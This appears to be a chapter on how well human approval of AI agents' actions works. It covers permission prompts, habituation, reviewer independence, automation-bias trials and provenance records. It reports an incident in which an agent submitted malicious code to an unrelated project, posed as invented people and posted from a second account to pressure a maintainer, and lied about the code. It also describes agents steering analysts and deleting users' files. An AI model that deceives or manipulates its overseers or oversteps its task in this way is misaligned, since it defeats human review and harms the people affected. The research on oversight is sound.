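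People who decline to delegate don't necessarily review closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for an agent that would handle their email, travel and purchases in a simulated day. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask". When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond their instructions, such as buying a lounge pass, they approved 133 of 199.

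*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that didn't show what the command would do to their files. A few reports involved both.

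Neither count measures rubber-stamping, because automatic approval is delegation and a user who approves an uninformative request may have read it carefully. The reports also come from people who had a complaint or a flaw to disclose, so they can't show how often either kind of approval leads to harm.

Earned trust means checking less because a system has done well under earlier checks. Suppose a developer has examined 300 of an agent's documentation changes, found no faults, and now checks one in ten. The developer's approval of an unchecked change rests on evidence about similar changes, and anyone relying on that approval should know that nobody examined the change itself. The trust is justified if the earlier checks could have exposed faults, if the new work resembles the old, and if the developer would notice a decline. A rubber-stamper has no such record and would keep approving at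 the same rate if an update made the agent worse.

Users of Claude Code change how they supervise it as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic study. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also nearly doubled over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* links that rise to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. An agent that runs unattended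 can do more in a single turn, so the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that people watch each action more closely.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement contains the largest set of figures on this question. It reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts. By contrast, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval.

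The same people can thus be quick to approve one kind of request and demanding about another, perhaps partly because some requests show them more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and previews of edits give the reviewer the most information, while the common single-line command gives the least. But people also reject plans because they would like the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting unsound plans.

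The 97% also leaves out requests that users had stopped seeing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how people respond to a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text was different.

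The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check that Anthropic was introducing to replace the prompts blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

Together, the testers and the check would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The check missed 116 commands, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses, a smaller share than they caught of the commands it blocked.

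We can roughly estimate how informative an approval is by combining the test results with the 97% approval rate. If nearly all real requests are sound, users approve about 97% of sound requests. The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12 (97 / 86.4) in favor of the request being sound, which is hardly more informative than no review. With the figure for sessions of 50 or more prompts, the ratio falls to 1.02. A refusal is more informative, with a ratio of about 4.5 (13.6 / 3) in favor of the request being dangerous.

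These ratios are rough because the two rates come from different people doing different work. The testers may have approved harmless commands more or less often than ordinary users do, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of those commands they refused. The 97% also includes any unsound requests that users approved. But even if the testers had approved every harmless command, their ratio would have been only 1.16.

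A more serious problem is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do at work. They had no projects of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the test environment could do real damage. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a few vigilant people would catch most of the dangerous commands they see or many people would each catch a few. The decline over a session may also partly reflect a change in who was responding, if people who click quickly see more prompts and so account for more of the later responses.

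Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was using it to justify a change to its product. It gives no matching count of harmless commands that the automated check blocked, and a check can reach 89% more easily if it also blocks a lot of ordinary work. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, given its size, but 13.6% shouldn't be used as a general estimate of how often people catch dangerous requests.

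Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but people chose which mode to use and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

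People can do better when the request is easier to understand. In another part of Yan's experiment, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions, all described in plain language. They approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required and 40.3% of the seven that went beyond it, a ratio of 2.3. Approval of the seven ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some participants may have welcomed. Besides getting clearer descriptions, these people had far fewer requests to judge, and more than a third of those requests went beyond the task.

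### Habituation and rare faults

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. People stop noticing a ticking clock, and studies of computer security have found that they pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. A permission prompt that looks the same each time and nearly always precedes a harmless command is likely to have this effect. About a third of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful about requests over time.

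The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, has a different cause. In visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image, people who rarely encounter a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. This can happen even when every image is new to them.

Waiting for stronger signs can be a sensible response to the odds. Reviewer B from the earlier example had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.12. Suppose that someone equally skilled wants to be right as often as possible and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. They should reject an item when it looks worse than the average sound item by more than

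d′/2 + ln(odds that an item is sound) / d′

standard deviations. If half the items are unsound, this reviewer catches about 86% of them. If only 2% are unsound, the odds are 49 to 1, and the reviewer catches about 22%. Their eyesight and knowledge are the same in both cases. They also make fewer mistakes in total than Reviewer B, about 17 per 1,000 items instead of 102, because they hardly ever reject a sound one.

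This reviewer isn't rubber-stamping, since they examine everything and base their decisions on what they see. But they still approve most of the faults the review is meant to catch. To catch more, they would need to know that approving a faulty item is much worse than refusing a sound one, or to see more faulty items, planted among the real ones. Telling them to concentrate wouldn't help. Habituated reviewers, by contrast, need fewer prompts, or prompts whose appearance changes with the risk.

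The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test could come from either effect. After clicking through 50 harmless prompts, a tester had seen the same box 50 times and had also learned that danger was rare.

Habituation is hard to separate from earned trust outside the laboratory. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews from a period of about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth.

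Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either. Yu and colleagues separated the effects of experience and date, and found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date. If approval had risen only because the agents improved, the date should have mattered more.

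Yu and colleagues take the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, reasoning that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect as closely. That inference is weak because people comment on lines mainly when they see something wrong, so better code would also produce fewer comments. Reviewers who had learned which of an agent's habits were harmless would comment less too. The study didn't measure how many faults the code contained, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as its main gap. Even in the later half, most reviews didn't end in approval, so these reviewers were far from approving everything.

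Deliberately planting errors in some changes could show whether experienced reviewers' trust is justified. It would be justified if they approved more sound changes than before and still caught as many planted errors. If they caught fewer, they had either stopped looking or now needed stronger signs of an error before rejecting a change.

### When skipping a check makes sense

People who click through prompts have a good defence, which is that checking often isn't worth the time. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause a loss that takes ten hours to repair, and a check has a 50% chance of catching it. On average, a check then saves

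1/1,000 × 1/2 × 600 minutes = 0.3 minutes

or 18 seconds. Opening the script behind a command and working out what it does usually takes longer. A developer who spent a minute on each of 100 requests would give up 100 minutes to save 30.

This defence becomes stronger as people get worse at checking. The table applies the same odds and loss to the catch rates from Anthropic's test.

| Who checks | Chance of catching the fault | Average time saved per check |
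|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 50% | 18 seconds |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 6 seconds |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2 seconds |
| Automated check | 89% | 32 seconds |

A tired reviewer who can spare only two seconds per request may be using their time well. The numbers also support using an automated check, which takes none of the user's time unless it blocks something.

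But the calculation treats all requests as equally risky. If nine in ten requests only read harmless files and the rest carry all the risk, one in 100 of the risky requests would cause the loss, so each risky request is worth a three-minute check. The defence therefore supports skipping most checks and doing a few properly, as many of the surveyed practitioners said they do, but not approving everything at the same speed.

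It also counts only the reviewer's own loss. In the invoice case, the user saves a few seconds by not opening the file, and the suppliers lose control of their data. If the ten-hour loss came with harm to other people equivalent to another 100 hours, a check would be worth 3.3 minutes to everyone combined but still only 18 seconds to the reviewer. A reviewer who considers only their own time will skip checks that the others would want.

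Some losses can't be repaired, so there is no repair time to put into the formula. Among the reports in Zhong's collection that covered recovery, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent, such as personal files without a backup. Of the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. A developer who estimates the risk from the project's value alone will often underestimate it.

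Reviewers also rarely know how likely a request is to be harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves 300 has a 74% chance of encountering no harmful ones. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 97%. A reviewer can't tell the two rates apart from a clean record of that length, although checking is worth ten times as much at the higher rate. Some harm may also go unnoticed. Most users in Zhong's reports noticed the damage at once, but about 10% found out later and 8% never did, and public reports surely miss many cases that users never noticed.

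The odds can also change because someone is trying to get a bad item approved. An attacker who knows that users never read a certain kind of request will put the harmful action there, so skipping those checks is reasonable only while nobody exploits it.

Recording a skipped check as an approval can mislead people, even when skipping it was reasonable. Someone who sees "approved" in a project's history will assume that a person examined the change. Recording the change as accepted without review would let them decide whether to check it themselves. Whether a reviewer deserves blame for a bad approval is a separate question that depends partly on how much time and information they had.

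### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, human review stopped an AI agent's determined attempt to get malicious code approved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the test and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

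SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer had outside help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had looked at the change and posted a warning. The agent altered the code, claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept it. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, used another AI model to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

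These reviewers could read the code itself, take their time, and test it without risking their own computers, which a user facing a permission prompt usually can't do. The student eventually based the decision on what the code did, so a better excuse from the agent couldn't change it.

The case shows that such review can work, but not how often. Malicious changes that maintainers approve may never come to light, so the known cases will tend to be those where review worked. AISI says that in several of the agents' attempts during the test, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

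The same agent wrote the comments from two accounts. When the second account joined the discussion, claiming to have reviewed the change independently and found it useful, the student began to doubt the warning and nearly backed down.

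## Whether the reviewer's judgment is independent

A second opinion from another person would have given the student good reason to reconsider, but this one came from the same agent, so it added no independent evidence.

A reviewer's judgment is independent to the extent that the AI system did not supply the facts and arguments behind it or influence which facts the reviewer looked at. For example, a radiologist who reads an X-ray before opening the AI's draft forms an independent view of it, while one who opens the draft first may search the same image mainly for what the draft mentions.

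A reviewer can pay close attention without judging independently. They can spend an hour on an item, understand every step and still arrive at the system's answer by following its reasoning. An independent reviewer can still agree with the system, and if they reach its answer by another route, their agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

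The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar gap inside organisations in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A manager can have formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority. If the manager knows little about the options and wants roughly the same things as the subordinate, the manager does best to accept the subordinate's proposal.

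Their model also shows why a good subordinate makes a manager less inquisitive. Let B be the value to the manager of the best project, e the chance that the subordinate knows the options, and α the chance that the subordinate's favourite project is also the manager's. A manager who investigates successfully gets B. One who learns nothing and approves the subordinate's proposal gets αeB on average. A successful investigation is therefore worth

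B − αeB = (1 − αe)B

If e is 60% and α is 70%, this comes to 58% of B. If both are 95%, it comes to about 10%, so a busy manager may reasonably stop looking.

People who approve AI work have formal authority, meaning the right to decide. As systems improve, reviewers may have less reason to investigate the work themselves, and real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, can pass to the system without anyone choosing that outcome.

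### Analysts whose agent had taken a side

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In its experiment, Herdağdelen and colleagues gave 50 professional analysts about an hour with Claude Code and data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise.

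The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to make four choices:

- They could measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare farms that had joined with farms that hadn't, adjusting for other differences, or compare how the two groups changed over time.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had joined or on the whole membership.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers.

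Both options were defensible each time. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese press account, reports that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

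On the four analytical choices, analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. Someone who saw only an analyst's choice could therefore have guessed how the coin landed, with odds of about 6 to 1 of being right. When the agent disagreed with a choice analysts had already made, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

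The analysts usually had no stated position to abandon. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's German account, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, and chance could explain it (p = 0.069). But the four earlier flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but it fits the design of the task, in which the earlier choices largely determined whether the estimate passed the threshold. An analyst who had accepted the agent's view on all four would have little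 left to decide, even if they made the final recommendation freely.

The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory can't explain the omission. Some may have found the arguments convincing and adopted them.

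People can underreport outside influence on their judgment. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave experienced estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Reviewers' own reports are therefore a poor test of whether their judgment was independent.

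A second reviewer who looked only for errors would also miss the agent's influence, as KIberblick points out, because a defensible choice contains no error. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests a more demanding standard for analysts. Before signing an analysis, they should be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives.

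The 86% figure comes from one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take a side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Analysts who already have firm views about their field might give way less often. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that.

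Experience and education didn't reliably protect the analysts, but 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Expertise did seem to help in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but both options in the farming task were valid, and the agent argued for one of them.

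The agent may also have improved the analysts' work. Another 11 people did the farming task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. But 新智元 reports that these 11 chose to work without AI, so the two groups may already have differed in skill or effort. The gap between six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50 is too big to put down to chance, but we can't tell how much of it the agent caused. If the agent caused much of it, an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence would get analyses that were more independent but had more mistakes.

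### When the system influences what people observe

Even reviewers who can check the facts may lose their independence, because a system can influence which facts they collect. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

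The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were worthless. In the first experiment, the 105 doctors who remained after exclusions generally trusted the labels anyway. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too.

Following a label can produce evidence that seems to support it. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. On average, 19.5 patients in the first group will recover and 13.5 in the second. The first group seems more responsive, but only because more of its members got the drug. To notice this, the doctor would have to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other. The same could happen to a code reviewer who examines only the files an agent calls risky. The reviewer would find faults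 only in those files, and conclude that the agent is good at identifying risk.

People can also be satisfied with advice that has misled them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Unlike the farming analysts, these participants had one option that was better than the rest. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In decisions about money, 87% and 79% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

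Access to AI advice can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. In two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had no AI to consult suspended judgment at rates of 36% and 44%. Just having the option to consult one nearly eliminated suspended judgment. "I can't tell" would often be the right response to an approval request like the invoice prompt, but many approval screens offer only yes and no.

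### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to protect independence is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing, because they force people to think when they might otherwise accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these techniques in 2021, including this one. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the techniques reduced over-reliance on AI, but people rated them less favourably than interfaces that took less effort.

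In a trial of heart-sound diagnosis, Schlicker and colleagues tested whether judging each case before seeing an AI's answer would help people notice that the AI had begun to fail. They told 48 participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. Half the participants saw its answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs.

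Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, every mistake meant accepting the AI's answer. People who judged first accepted it 48% of the time, and the others accepted it 35% of the time.

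The gap between the groups could still be due to chance. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads in the paper puts the margin of error at about 14 points, slightly more than the gap. The trial provides no evidence that judging first helps in this setting, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

Participants who judged first didn't become significantly less accurate over the four blocks in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. They still had a useful independent judgment when the system failed, but they gave some of it up when they revised their answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only 12.5% of participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

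Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of this sample, so practising doctors might do better, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. The last block was unusual because the sound and its visual display came from different recordings. The researchers intended this as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it makes the scores in that block harder to interpret. A real system might also fail less abruptly.

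The trial shows that judging first isn't a dependable remedy, though it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, which came from a different task. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think harder, has failed without AI too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which it did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. It may work better when people have the knowledge to reach a good answer and a reason to stand by it, whereas participants in the heart-sound trial had been given a reason to abandon theirs.

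### Would any wrong advice have the same effect?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

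Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases with no planted error. If the flawed set did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

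Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have this effect. The trial can't test this, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the 20 hours of training made the doctors more cautious. The Greek grading experiment did vary the supposed source, and the AI label made a significant difference only to how teachers corrected overly harsh grades. An answer may therefore have more influence in some situations when it comes from a machine, but much of the effect could come from seeing any answer at all.

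Even if wrong advice from any source would have misled the doctor, the doctor's approval still depends on the advice, so the objection changes little for someone relying on that approval. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Training people about the weaknesses of AI addresses only the extra influence that advice has because it comes from AI, while giving them other evidence about the case could help whatever the source of the error.

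A 2026 trial gave doctors some evidence of that kind. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

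The researchers call this a nudge, but it also used red lights to show physicians which recommendations to doubt, based on case ratings from three language models from different families. Participants in the heart-sound trial who judged first got no such information. The nudge trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure, but the ratings seem the more likely cause, since only they distinguished good advice from bad. They also shifted some of the physician's reliance from one model to three others, which is an improvement only if the others don't make the same mistakes.

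### Deferring to a better judge

Reviewers who follow an AI can point out in their defense that it is often more accurate than they are. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

This is a good argument about what the reviewer should do. But a reviewer who accepts everything is as likely to approve bad work as good work, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the system's own recommendation.

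Reviewers can defer to the system's answer without discarding their own. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, while a reviewer working alone would get 80 right. The table compares a reviewer who accepts the system's answers with one who records their own answers first. In the last row, the reviewer also gets wrong half of the questions that the system gets wrong.

| | Cases where they agree | System wrong when they agree | System wrong when they disagree | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
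|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts every answer | 100 | 10% | – | 1 |
| Reviewer answers first, unrelated mistakes | 74 | 2.7% | 31% | 4 |
| Reviewer answers first, overlapping mistakes | 80 | 6.3% | 25% | 1.7 |

Even when the reviewer and the system disagree, the system is more likely to be right, so following it is still the best policy if there is no time for further checking. But recording the disagreements shows which cases to check again. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, a third person who examined only the 26 disputed cases would see eight of the system's ten errors. If the reviewer accepts everything, all ten errors remain among the 100 cases, with nothing to distinguish them.

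The last row shows how much the overlap matters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that the value of human oversight in medicine depends on whether the clinician and the model err on the same cases, and that health systems should audit whether they do.

Working with AI can make a reviewer's mistakes overlap more with the AI's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments of AI outputs from 416 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant, according to Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*. But people working alone caught 36.7% of the AI's errors, while people with assistance caught 20.6%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this drop.

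Shi and colleagues also combined human and AI judgments statistically. On average, the combinations did little better than whichever source was better alone, so the gains in the table may be hard to achieve in practice.

Help from an AI doesn't always have this drawback. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether court filings meet the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 6% and their time per requirement fell by over 25%. They raised fewer false alarms without any sign of missing more problems. The assistant cited its sources, so reviewers could base their decisions on the documents as well as on its answer. But it still influenced where they looked, and they could miss a problem in a passage it didn't cite.

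The argument for deference also depends on knowing that the system is the better judge of the case. In the heart-sound trial, the 96% figure described the AI's past performance and soon stopped being true. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice such a decline than a doctor under time pressure, because they can track results across many patients. An average can also hide the cases where a person should have kept their own view. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

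In the farming study, the argument applies to only part of the work. An analyst may have had good reason to trust the agent's code, but not its preference for one defensible measure over another, which a coin flip had determined. The analysts had no obvious way to tell the two kinds of help apart, since both came from the same agent in the same conversation.

When a reviewer defers to the AI system, their approval still shows that someone with the right to refuse chose not to, and perhaps that nothing looked absurd. Any further confidence has to come from the system's record.

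### Several approvals from one model

Organisations often require more than one approval for important decisions, on the assumption that several people are unlikely to make the same mistake. The likelihood ratios of several approvals can be multiplied if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. For two reviewers and an unsound item, this means that

P(both approve | unsound) = P(first approves | unsound) × P(second approves | unsound)

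and the same must hold for sound items. Suppose three reviewers are each as good as Reviewer B, who approves 90% of sound items and 20% of unsound ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve 72.9% of sound items and 0.8% of unsound ones. Three approvals then have a likelihood ratio of 91.

If all three reviewers base their decisions entirely on the same AI-written summary, and so always approve or refuse together, three approvals have the same ratio as one, 4.5. If they decide together in half the cases and separately in the rest, all three will approve 81.5% of sound items and 10.4% of unsound ones, a ratio of only 7.8. Even occasional reliance on a shared source removes most of the value of the extra approvals, because nearly all the unsound items that all three approve are ones they decided on together.

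When the researchers ran the farming study's agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, which gives some idea of how strong a shared influence could be. Coin flips in the experiment pushed different analysts in different directions, which made the agent's influence visible. In ordinary use, the same agent would push most analysts the same way. Ten analysts at ten organisations might then reach the same conclusion by the same method, and a reader could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

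Using different models can help, as it may have in the nudge trial. But models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes, so an organisation would need to test how often they fail on the same items before counting their agreement as separate evidence.

Reviewers can safely rely on the same primary evidence, as long as it is sound and contains the fact that matters. In the invoice case, a second approver who opened report.csv could see the raw rows, while one who asked the same assistant as the first approver would add almost nothing.

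## Evidence that does not rest on the model's word

A preview of report.csv that didn't come from the agent would settle the invoice case. A label such as "rows 1 to 5 of 1,200" would also show the user how much of the file they hadn't seen.

Such a preview has four properties that make evidence useful for approval:

- It would look different if the item were unsound.
- The system under review did not write it.
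- The reviewer can check it in the time available.
- It shows its own gaps.

Evidence without the first property, like the file name in the invoice prompt, has a likelihood ratio of 1. The other three properties determine whether a reviewer can use evidence that does differ between sound and unsound work. A system that writes its own evidence can make unsound work look sound. A reviewer who runs out of time may never reach the relevant line, and one who can't see what is missing may take the absence of reported problems as a sign that the work is sound.

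Strength in one property can make up for weakness in another. For instance, a reviewer can rely on a proof that a model wrote if an independent program has checked every step.

### Records of what the agent did

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested how much a trustworthy record helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests. Half of the requests were harmless and half breached the user's instructions.

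| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Likelihood ratio of approval | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 1.67 | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 2.08 | 23 seconds |
| All of that, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 2.69 | 39 seconds |
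| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 3.55 | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the consequence screen displayed the user's restriction verbatim and, just above the buttons, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries the statement was based on. The screen did not label the transfer a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction.

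Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, which cut false approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. It is uncertain whether arranging those facts in the consequence screen helped further. After adjustment, its false approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on both screens.

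Reviewers with more evidence were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, and more willing to refuse. Between the description screen and the consequence screen, d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish the two, rose from about 1.26 to 1.77, and the threshold for refusing (c) fell from 0.75 to 0.19. Suppose these rates held for 1,000 requests, of which 20 were unsafe. With the consequence screen, reviewers would stop 15 unsafe requests instead of nine, but they would also refuse 139 harmless ones instead of 82. That is about nine more needless refusals for each additional unsafe request stopped, which may be acceptable for requests to send files to outsiders but too many for requests to run tests.

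The rates probably wouldn't hold at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two and people search less carefully for rare faults. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid participants from social media, had only 20 people use each screen, and did not register their analysis in advance.

The consequence screen is designed to show evidence from a recorder that captures the agent's actions and their effects and never reads the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the software attaches the history of everything that went into it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw rows whatever the agent calls it.

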